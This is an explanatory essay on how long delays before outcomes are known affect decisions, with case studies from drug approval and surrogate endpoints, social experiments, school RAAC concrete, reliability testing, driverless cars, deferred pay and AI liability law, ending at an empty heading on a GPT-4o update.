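| Quinidine for atrial fibrillation | Normal rhythm after a year in 50% of patients, against 25% without it | 2.9%, against 0.8% without it |
| Milrinone for heart failure | Better heart output and exercise tolerance | 29%, against 23% on placebo |
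| Various cholesterol-lowering treatments, 50 trials | Cholesterol down by 10% on average | Up by 1% |
| Simvastatin for people with heart disease | Cholesterol down by 25% | Down by 30% |

Cholesterol appears as both a failed and a successful surrogate, so a surrogate's reliability depends on the treatment as well as the disease. Fleming and DeMets were collecting examples of misleading surrogates, so their list can't show how often surrogates mislead. Estimating that frequency requires a group of drugs chosen without regard to how they turned out.

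### Accelerated approval

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway comes close to providing such a group. The agency created it in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, so that people with serious illnesses and few options would not have to wait for final outcomes. It works as follows:

1. The company runs a trial with an early measurement, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink.
2. The FDA decides whether the effect on that measurement is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. If so, it approves the drug and the company can sell it.
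3. The company has to carry out a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval into a regular one. If it fails, the company can withdraw the drug for that use, or the FDA can withdraw the approval.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of the 46 uses that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up, 20 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, 19 (41%) had not, and seven (15%) had no results yet. Just over half of the uses with results had a proven benefit.

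A drug without a proven benefit may still work. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) points out that the researchers used only the confirmatory trials, and that larger studies with longer follow-up might have found benefits. A trial may also have been too small to detect a modest gain in survival. The 43% is best read as the share of drugs whose early promise trials had verified after five years.

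Some approvals continued even though trials had not verified a benefit. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 approvals into regular ones, and companies or the agency had withdrawn ten. Only 20 uses had shown a benefit, so at least nine received regular approval without one. Of the 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, 19 rested on survival, 28 rested on a surrogate (most often the time until the cancer grew or the patient died), and one was granted despite a negative trial.

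A confirmatory trial that uses a surrogate shortens the wait again, but it leaves open whether the drug improves the outcome the surrogate is meant to predict. This is like checking one forecast against another instead of against the actual result. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval also covered a different use from the original one, such as treating patients at an earlier stage of treatment. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Cliff, who co-wrote the study, as saying that "you want to see multiple endpoints pointed in the right direction."

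Liu and colleagues also report that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of this fall may be due to when the study ended. The study period was long enough to include withdrawals nearly ten years after approval for drugs from 2013 but not for drugs from 2017, so the slowest withdrawals of the later drugs are missing. The same bias can't explain why the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, because missing slow cases would make that time look shorter.

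The delay before negative trial results varies widely. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes earlier work by Hwang and colleagues on four cancer uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA and were later withdrawn. The first negative confirmatory results became public 12 to 113 months after approval. As the headline suggests, a late confirmatory trial may itself be a bad sign. A company with doubts about its drug has little reason to hurry, since it can keep selling the drug until the result arrives.

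### Makena

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how a short biological wait can turn into a long institutional one. Women started the injections between the 16th and 21st week of pregnancy, so the outcome was known within about five months. The FDA nevertheless took twelve years to withdraw its approval:

- 2003: a trial of 463 women reports births before 37 weeks in 36% of those who received the hormone and 55% of those who received a placebo.
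- 2009: the confirmatory trial starts to enrol women.
- February 2011: the FDA grants accelerated approval. The surrogate is birth before 37 weeks, and the outcome that matters is the baby's health.
- March 2019: the company announces that the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, has failed. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of the treated group and 11.5% of the placebo group, and the babies did no better.
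- October 2019: the FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- October 2020: the agency's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing.
- October 2022: after the hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market.
- April 2023: the FDA withdraws the approval.

Accumulating cases took most of the first eight years after approval. Approval itself slowed this, because American women who could get the drug from their doctor had little reason to risk a placebo, and the company recruited most participants abroad. Deciding what to do about a known result took the last four years. Neither period reflects how long it takes to find out whether one baby is born early.

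In CAST, the heart drugs improved the surrogate by suppressing arrhythmias, but deaths rose anyway, whereas Makena's apparent effect on its surrogate, premature birth, disappeared in the larger trial. The company argued that the women in that trial had a lower risk than those in the 2003 trial, and that the drug might still help women at high risk. Their risk was indeed lower, but that did not show that the drug worked in either group.

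### The case for early access

A patient with a year to live can't wait four years for the result of a confirmatory trial, and has to choose on early evidence whatever the regulator does. Holding back a drug that works means some patients die sooner. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, received accelerated approval in 2001 based on blood and chromosome tests, and long follow-up later confirmed that it greatly extended survival. For a patient with no good alternative, a roughly even chance of a proven benefit may well be worth the side effects.

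The argument is much weaker for people who are fairly well. CAST's patients had mild symptoms or none, and most would have survived the trial without treatment, so they had a lot to lose. The argument also depends on patients knowing how uncertain the benefit is. In Medical Xpress (2024), the cancer specialist Jennifer Litton says "you shouldn't overpromise" and advises doctors to explain whether a drug has shrunk tumours or only kept them stable.

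In December 2022, Congress passed a reform that keeps early access but is meant to shorten the wait for confirmatory results or withdrawal. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report on progress twice a year, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. It first used that procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024, seven months later, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so the faster decision did little to protect patients.

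It is too early to tell whether the reform has made confirmatory trials faster. The drugs approved in 2023, the first full year under the new rules, won't have five years of follow-up until 2028. Before then, counts of overdue trials could show whether companies are starting them on time, but not whether more of the drugs work.

### Treatments that companies don't test

All these cases concern drugs that somebody chose to develop. Budish and colleagues ask whether a long wait stops companies from developing others. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies tend to file when they discover a compound, so every year of trials uses up a year of protected sales. If nothing else took any time, a three-year trial would leave 17 years of protection and an 18-year trial would leave two. American law can restore up to five years, which is less than the 15-year gap. Companies would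 be even less likely to develop drugs that need long trials if their managers cared too much about quick profits.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. It used survival time to estimate how long a trial would have to last. Cancers that had spread, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localised cancers, with a rate of about 70%, had about 6,000, and only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Each ten-point increase in the survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

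Companies' avoidance of early cancers held up when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, and again when they adjusted for the years of life lost to each cancer. This suggests that lower demand for the treatments does not explain the pattern.

Early cancers might also be scientifically harder to treat. The study examined this using leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted blood counts and bone marrow tests as surrogates for survival. Among the FDA-approved drugs in its data, 92% of those for these cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for other cancers. Trials of blood cancers did not become rarer as survival lengthened.

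Blood cancers had more trials than other cancers only where the surrogate shortened the wait. Where patients die quickly, and a surrogate saves little time, the two groups had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers had more trials because they are easier to study, they should have more at every survival rate. Comparing the two groups also produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that cutting a year from the path to market raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

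Running fewer slow trials is not necessarily a mistake, since society also benefits from getting treatments sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public with private funding. Each ten-point rise in the survival rate was associated with about 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop for privately funded trials was about 4.4 percentage points larger. Excluding six trials whose dates were probably wrong, all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a listed funder were publicly funded. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

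On this evidence, the wait probably discourages investment. Its effect is harder to separate from that of the trial's cost, because a surrogate endpoint usually makes a trial both shorter and cheaper. The comparison between public and private funders helps somewhat, since public funders also have to pay for long trials, but they may be less sensitive to cost. About half the trials didn't report who paid for them, and a count of trials doesn't measure their size or quality. Blood cancers may also differ from other cancers in ways that matter only when patients live longer.

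Budish and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect comes from patents and how much from impatience. In a later review, Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) found surprisingly little evidence on how strongly patent length affects research. If patents are the main cause, lawmakers could start the patent term when a drug reaches the market. That would make long trials more attractive to companies, but the trials would still take just as long.

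Surrogate endpoints would shorten the long waits for trial results. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of these waits, compared with a world in which waits for other cancers were as short as those for blood cancers. Survival did improve more for blood cancers, which suggests that the extra research on them was useful. But the estimate assumes that extra research on other cancers would be equally productive, and making the waits that short would require surrogates as dependable as blood counts. If the only surrogates available were as poor as the one in CAST, approving drugs based on them could cause deaths instead.

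### AI-designed drugs

So far, AI has mainly sped up the part of drug development that comes before testing in patients. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company says it went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. A trial of the drug in 71 patients began in 2023, and the results appeared in a journal in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

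That is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is early to measure lung capacity. Older drugs for the disease were approved after trials that measured it for about a year. Discovering rentosertib quickly does not change how fast untreated patients' lungs deteriorate, so a trial would need about as long to show that the drug slows the decline.

In December 2025, Takeda announced that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which Nimbus Therapeutics developed with computer simulation and machine learning, had succeeded in two final-stage trials. The main results came after 16 weeks of treatment, because psoriasis visibly improves within weeks. A drug discovered by older methods would also have been measured at 16 weeks. At the start of 2026, no AI-designed drug had won approval.

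Early signs of benefit may also not be confirmed for drugs that AI helped to find. Recursion used its AI platform to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, brain scans suggested a benefit. The company stopped development in May 2025, when results from longer treatment failed to confirm it.

AI could still shorten clinical trials by finding more effective drugs, whose benefits can be detected with fewer events, or by finding suitable patients faster. But it could lengthen trials for some diseases. If faster discovery produces ten candidates for a rare disease instead of two, all ten trials have to recruit from the same small group of patients.

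## Case histories from public policy and infrastructure

Governments occasionally assign people to a policy at random and follow them for years. Two American social experiments ran long enough for researchers to compare early results with later ones. Measuring the later outcomes required little new data collection, because officials were already collecting tax returns and school records, but researchers had to wait for the children in the experiments to grow up.

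### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 poor families living in public housing in five large cities. Officials assigned each family at random to one of three groups. One group received a counsellor and a voucher for private rent, which for the first year they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received an ordinary housing voucher, and the control group received neither form of help.

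The official final evaluation, published in 2011, used earnings data from 2008 and surveys from 2008 and 2009. It found no effect on the children's economic outcomes. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax returns up to 2012 and looked separately at children who were under 13 at assignment. In their mid-twenties, those whose families had been offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the control group. Only 48% of these families used the voucher. For children whose families did, the estimated gain was $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average. Among children aged 13 to 18 at assignment, those whose families had been offered the voucher earned $967 a year less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

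Chetty and colleagues then worked out what they would have found with less data:

| Who and when | Effect of the offer on yearly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at assignment, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| The same, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 at assignment, earnings at 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |
| All children, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |

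By 2008 the estimate for the younger children was already as large as the final one, but only 552 of them had turned 24, too few to distinguish it from zero. A bigger experiment would have solved that problem. It would still have found little effect on earnings at ages 16 to 21, where the 95% interval runs from about −$480 to +$420, because the gain appeared only once the children had finished their education and started work. The +$303 estimate results from averaging the younger children's gains with the older children's losses, not from delay.

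Anyone who searches enough subgroups will find a gain by luck. A study of more than five million families that had moved gave Chetty and colleagues a reason to expect this one. They also shuffled the assignments 5,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a subgroup with equally strong results on all five main outcomes.

The evaluators' early finding of no effect on the parents' earnings held up. Tax data up to 2012 gave an estimate of −$354 a year, with a standard error of $622, and the effect stayed near zero throughout the first ten years after assignment. A null result at five years was more trustworthy for the parents because they were already old enough to work when they moved, so a better neighbourhood could have changed their earnings straight away.

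Part of the result is still a forecast. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a young child raises lifetime earnings by $302,000, and that a family with two young children will generate about $22,400 in extra tax, far more than the $3,783 cost of counselling. Both estimates depend on the 31% gain lasting for a whole career, and the youngest people in the analysis won't turn 65 until the 2050s.

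### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme

The early data from Moving to Opportunity missed a gain, while those from a study of pre-kindergarten in Tennessee showed an effect with the wrong sign. The state offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from poor families. In 2009 and 2010 some sites had more applicants than places, so researchers arranged for 79 of them to admit children by lottery. They followed 1,852 children who were offered a place and 1,138 who went on a waiting list.

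About 1,070 of the children also took tests given by the researchers. By the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the offer of a place had raised their scores by 0.158 standard deviations, according to *A Reanalysis of the Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, report the state test results for the full sample:

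| When | Test | Effect of being offered a place (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-kindergarten | Researchers' tests | +0.158 |
| End of kindergarten | Researchers' tests | About 0 |
| Third grade | State reading test | −0.062 |
| Third grade | State maths test | −0.119 |
| Sixth grade | State English test | −0.128 |
| Sixth grade | State maths test | −0.178 |

A loss of 0.178 standard deviations would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 43rd percentile. By sixth grade, 27.3% of the children offered a place had a disciplinary offence on record, compared with 23.4% of the others. Durkin and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. About a tenth of the children had no sixth-grade results, but filling in the missing scores statistically hardly changed the test-score losses.

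The early gain was real. It was more than three times its standard error, and *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (Pion and Lipsey, 2022) also found gains at kindergarten entry, using a different method and a sample of 5,189 children. Brookings' *Expectations of sustained effects from scaled up pre-K* reports that kindergarten teachers also rated the children who had attended as better prepared. Testing more four-year-olds would only have increased confidence in the early gain, which didn't last.

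Durkin and colleagues suggest that the programme mostly taught skills with a ceiling, such as knowing the letters of the alphabet, which other children pick up in kindergarten. That would explain why the gain vanished but not why it turned into a loss. They suggest possible reasons for the loss, for example that adults control the children's behaviour in classes of 20 four-year-olds, but the trial did not test these. A surrogate index would probably have failed here too if its weights came from children who had learned their letters at home.

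Some of this delay was avoidable. Tennessee expanded the programme, which serves about 18,000 children a year, across the state in 2005. The trial began four years later, and its sixth-grade results appeared in 2022. Starting the lotteries with the expansion would have produced every result four years earlier, though the children would still have taken seven years to get from pre-kindergarten to the end of sixth grade.

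Even sixth grade may be too early to measure the full effects of Tennessee's programme. The Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids* notes that children who won places in Boston's public pre-kindergarten by lottery showed no gain in test scores but were more likely to attend college later. The Tennessee children were due to finish high school in 2023 and 2024. The project described in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021) followed them through high school, collecting graduation records and college entrance scores. A later gain would change the case for the programme, though it would not cancel the losses at school.

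### Lightweight concrete in British schools

Buildings seldom have a comparison group or a planned date for checking the outcome. Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) is a light concrete full of air bubbles. According to the Department for Education's *Background on RAAC management information*, builders used it from the 1950s until the mid-1990s, often as panels for flat roofs. Engineers expected the panels to last about 30 years, so the oldest reached that age by the 1980s.

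| Date | What happened | What a cheap check could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to mid-1990s | Builders install the panels | Whether each panel rests on enough of the wall |
| 1996 | The Building Research Establishment reports sagging, cracks and rusting steel in older panels, but no evidence of danger to the people below | Which schools have the panels, and which of those sag or leak |
| July 2018 | Part of a primary school roof in Kent collapses at a weekend, about a day after the first signs of strain; nobody is hurt | The same |
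| 2019 | A safety committee of structural engineers warns that panels from before 1980 are past their expected life | The same |
| March 2022 | The Department for Education asks those responsible for schools in England whether they have RAAC | The same |
| Summer 2023 | Panels that inspectors had rated "not critical" fail | Very little about when a given panel would fall |
| 31 August 2023 | Days before term, the department tells 104 schools and colleges to vacate the affected rooms | |

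Some of the faults dated from construction. If a panel rested on too little of the wall, a supervisor could have found out with a tape measure on the day builders laid it. Finding missing steel inside a panel was harder because it required a detector or drilling.

Finding out whether a school had RAAC usually required old drawings or an engineer to look above the ceiling, and asbestos made this harder in some buildings. The department's surveys of school building condition between 2017 and 2019 were visual and did not assess structural safety. According to the National Audit Office, the department had confirmed RAAC in 65 schools by May 2023. By October 2024 the count was 237 schools and colleges. The increase came entirely from identifying RAAC that was already in the buildings.

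Most of the five-year delay between the Kent collapse and the closures was therefore avoidable. Officials are harder to blame for the 22 years before the collapse, since the 1996 report had found no danger. Still, with a list of affected schools compiled during those years, the department could have acted within weeks of the collapse instead of starting to search.

Inspection could not have removed the rest of the delay. The Education Committee's *England's fragile school estate needs permanent solutions despite progress on RAAC* explains that RAAC past its intended life can collapse without warning. After the failures of summer 2023, the Department for Education stopped relying on the condition of the panels. Its *What we're doing to permanently remove RAAC from schools and colleges* (2024) describes the new advice, which was to vacate any area known to contain RAAC until it had been made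 safe.

Repairs have also taken years. St John's Catholic Primary in Rickmansworth closed in February 2022 and in 2026 became the first RAAC school to be fully rebuilt (Dyson, *The four-year journey of the first RAAC school rebuild*, 2026). In September 2025, the department said that 52 schools were free of RAAC and 71 more were being rebuilt (The Construction Index, *Progress being made with RAAC removal*, 2025). By a later count, 62 schools and colleges were free of it and £211 million had been spent (News on the Block, *Primary schools account for 50% of RAAC-affected education establishment*).

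Dyson (2026) reports in *In delivery?* that in October 2026 building work had still not started at 100 RAAC schools that had been promised a rebuild. The official count of schools being rebuilt seems to include many where building has not begun. The government's deadline for removing RAAC from schools is the next general election, but it exempts schools in the rebuilding programme (Department for Education, *Education Secretary sets timeline for RAAC removal in schools*).

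The Education Committee wants a structured survey of higher-risk buildings every three to five years. With that interval, a visible fault that appears at a random moment would go unnoticed for an average of one and a half to two and a half years. *Government responds to MPs' report on RAAC and school estate* (Education Committee, 2026) reports that, from autumn 2026, the government is also asking those who run school buildings to confirm that they meet its management standards. *DfE's school condition data was 'incomplete', official says* (Dyson, 2026) reports that a senior official admitted in November 2026 that the condition data used to decide repair funding had been "incomplete".

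### How cases come to be known

RAAC is a famous case because roofs fell in. A material that worried engineers in 1996 but has held up since would not have prompted a parliamentary report. Social experiments also attract attention when a later result overturns an earlier one. These cases therefore can't show how often an early reading misleads, and neither can the list of misleading surrogates in medicine. The nine trials in development economics described earlier are a better guide, because nobody picked them for their reversals.

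Case histories without a comparison group also make it hard to separate causes. Poor manufacture, short supports, leaking roofs and limited repair budgets all contributed to the problems with RAAC, and politicians had little to gain from prevention, since voters seldom reward preparedness. We can show that the department could have known sooner where the panels were, but the number of closures this would have prevented is guesswork because it depends on what ministers would have spent.

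### Rare failures and ageing

Thirty years without a collapse can mean that collapses are rare or that the roof isn't old enough to fail yet. Observing more roofs of the same age would help detect rare collapses, but not those that happen only in older roofs.

For rare failures, suppose a device fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

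hours needed = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which takes about 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. That is about 342,000 years of testing with one unit, or 342 years with a thousand running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing can't establish such low rates for software. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because it is just as hard to show by testing that they don't fail together.

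Checking each hour of the test may take almost no effort, and each failure would be obvious at once. The test is long only because failures are rare, so adding units shortens it in proportion. With 342,000 units, it would take a year.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but ageing can change the rate. Suppose a type of roof panel never fails in its first 30 years, then fails at 2% a year. An owner who watches a thousand new panels for 30 years collects 30,000 panel-years without a failure, and the formula puts the failure rate below one in 10,000 a year. In the next year, about 20 panels fail. Watching a million new panels for the same 30 years would have made the owner more confident without showing what happens after year 30. Inspecting older panels elsewhere would have been more useful, since the condition of a school built in 1960 gives some warning about one built in 1990.

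When no older examples exist, engineers try to age a product faster in a laboratory. They expose it to more heat, moisture or load than it will meet in use and convert the test time into normal time. For damage caused by a chemical reaction that heat speeds up, the usual conversion is the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the energy the reaction needs to get going, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that will work at 25°C ages about 96 times as fast at 85°C, so 1,000 hours in the oven stand for about 11 years. If E is really 0.5, the factor is only 26, and the same test stands for three years.

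The method assumes that the product would fail in the same way in normal use, only later. Heat may cause damage that would never occur at room temperature, or fail to cause the damage that matters. For example, an oven could dry out a concrete panel and so protect its steel, which would rust under a leaking roof. Engineers can check the assumption by comparing test samples with parts that have aged naturally, but this again requires waiting for parts to age.

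### Counting miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The distance is long because road deaths are rare per mile. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles an hour around the clock. Showing a small improvement over human drivers is much harder. For a 20% lower death rate, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years.

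Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. These figures imply a pace of roughly 200 million miles a year, about nine times the imagined fleet's. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over their first 127 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Such crashes are common enough that a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how it estimates the human crash rate.

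There are still too few deaths to compare death rates. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a 25% chance of having no deaths over that distance. In 2025, people died in two crashes involving Waymo cars, and in both, another driver had hit the Waymo from behind.

A large improvement in safety would show up much sooner than a small one. If driverless cars cut the death rate by 80%, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer than the average driver. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would reach that total in early 2028. The comparison would also have to account for road type, since the national average includes motorways and country roads, where crashes happen at higher speeds than in most of Waymo's driving.

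Waymo also keeps changing its software. Miles driven in 2024 are evidence about the 2024 version, and they count towards the total only if later versions are at least as safe. A larger fleet also can't settle questions about wear, because 200 million miles in fairly new cars provide little evidence about ten-year-old sensors and brakes.

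## Who answers for late results, and how AI advice is corrected in time

Many of the people who chose lightweight concrete roofs for British schools had retired by 2023, when the roofs forced schools to close. When a decision's results take a long time to appear, the person responsible has often left by then. Elections, pay rules, lawsuits and insurance can keep someone answerable in the meantime.

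Voters could hold governments answerable for late results by rewarding those that prepare for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied American data on natural disasters, government spending and presidential elections. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. This gives governments an electoral reason to neglect preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevents about $15 of future damage.

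Timing probably explains part of this. If a county has a 10% chance of a serious flood each year, there is a 66% chance that none comes during a four-year term, in which case the politicians who funded a levee face the next election before anyone has seen it work. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because the damage a levee prevents is hard to see even after a flood, while a relief payment is obvious to the person who receives it. The voting data don't separate the two effects.

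### Pay that waits for the result

A bank can tie pay to late results by deferring part of a bonus and cancelling it if losses appear. It can also demand back money it has already paid (clawback). British regulators require deferral for staff whose decisions could seriously harm the bank. The Bank of England's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) states that the purpose is to align those people's incentives with the long-term interests of the firm and the economy.

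In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years, from five or seven depending on the person's role, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Banks must now hold back 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Previously the 60% rate applied to the whole bonus once it reached £500,000. For a bonus of £1 million, the deferred part falls from £600,000 to £468,000. Recovering a bonus is harder than withholding it, and the manager who approved a loan may already have the whole bonus if the loan goes bad in its sixth year.

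It is hard to tell how much deferral changes behaviour, because regulators tightened pay rules, capital requirements and supervision at around the same time after the 2008 financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) provide some indirect evidence in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They found that chief executives lost heavily on shares in their own banks during the crisis, but that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better. Deferral can discourage bankers from taking risks they recognise, but it is much less useful against risks they don't recognise. The effect of the shorter British deferral periods will also take years to show, since many loans made in 2026 won't fail until the 2030s.

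### Claims, insurance and bonds

Courts can make people pay for late harm, but only within time limits. In England, someone who finds hidden damage caused by negligence can generally sue within three years of discovering it, but no later than 15 years after the negligent act. Such a claim over a roof built in 1990 would have expired in 2005, 13 years before the collapse in Kent. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They generally end a producer's liability after ten years, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from bad pension advice.

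These limits exist because witnesses forget, records disappear and companies can't keep money in reserve forever. Extending them also achieves little if the company no longer exists when the harm appears.

Insurance can still pay claims after an adviser has closed, depending on the type of policy. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, however late the claim is made. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so a customer who discovers a loss after the adviser has closed may get nothing.

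A bond is more secure because a company has to provide money or a guarantee before it starts work. American coal companies, for example, must post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine. Regulators keep part of the bond for at least five years after replanting, or ten in dry regions, because it takes that long to see whether the plants survive.

There is some evidence that such requirements change behaviour. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a rule that made Texan oil and gas producers post bonds or show other financial cover. Some small producers, often those with poor environmental records, left the industry, and environmental damage fell. Many that left had probably been relying on bankruptcy to avoid cleanup costs.

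### The defendant who cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit also loses its effect when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the company expects to lose $100 million and has good reason to spend on prevention. If it would cost $1 trillion, the total expected harm is $10 billion, but the company still expects to lose only $100 million. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI could cause harm on this scale, and that a company facing bankruptcy either way has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

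Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making AI companies pay earlier. If an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation. According to a Harvard College (2026) announcement for a talk by Weil, the plan also includes strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

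As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains, the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In a simplified version

extra damages per accident = expected uninsurable harm / expected number of such accidents

Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident that reveals the same danger, the company should pay $10 billion in extra damages if that accident happens. If the chance is only 1%, the figure rises to $100 billion, which again may be more than the company can pay, so the plan also needs insurance.

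To calculate the damages, a court must estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the damages are ten times too high. Too few long-range forecasts have been checked against outcomes to settle a dispute over that chance.

The smaller accident is also a surrogate for the catastrophe, and a company could eliminate the surrogate without becoming safer. For example, it could block the kinds of mistakes that lead to lawsuits but leave the system's underlying tendencies unchanged. To avoid this, the extra damages would have to be largest for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

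In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. He also accepts that it can't deal well with races between companies, because if one company's progress pushes its rivals to take more risks, a court can't reasonably hold that company liable for the harm they cause.

Other legal scholars want liability to play a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung regard it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people. The choice depends partly on who can better judge the risk in advance. A regulator has to decide before any harm occurs which precautions are adequate, while strict liability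 leaves that decision to the company, which usually knows more about its own system. But a lawsuit can start only after an accident, so liability protects the first victims only if the threat of a lawsuit has already changed the company's behaviour.

### Advice already acted on

An AI system can also give a lot of bad advice before anyone learns that it is bad. If people act on the advice straight away, then

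unresolved advice = recommendations per day × delay in days

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each result takes 180 days to arrive, it will have made 180,000 recommendations by the time the first result arrives. Each extra day the developers take to recognise a problem and stop the advice adds another 1,000.

A thousand human advisers who each see one person a day would have just as many recommendations outstanding, but their mistakes would be more varied. If each human recommendation has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 3,600 of the 180,000 will be wrong, almost certainly between 3,400 and 3,800. Now suppose one AI system gives all the advice and has a 2% chance of a flaw that makes every recommendation wrong. The average is still 3,600, but there is a 98% chance of no mistakes and a 2% chance of 180,000.

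Real flaws seldom affect every answer. Human advisers also share some mistakes because they read the same textbooks. Using several AI systems may not do much to avoid shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

A shared model makes correction faster once someone has found the mistake. Retraining 1,000 human advisers could take months, while a developer can replace a model for everyone within a day. But replacing the model protects only future users. The people who received the 180,000 outstanding recommendations still have to find out that their advice was bad and undo what they can.

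### The GPT-4o update

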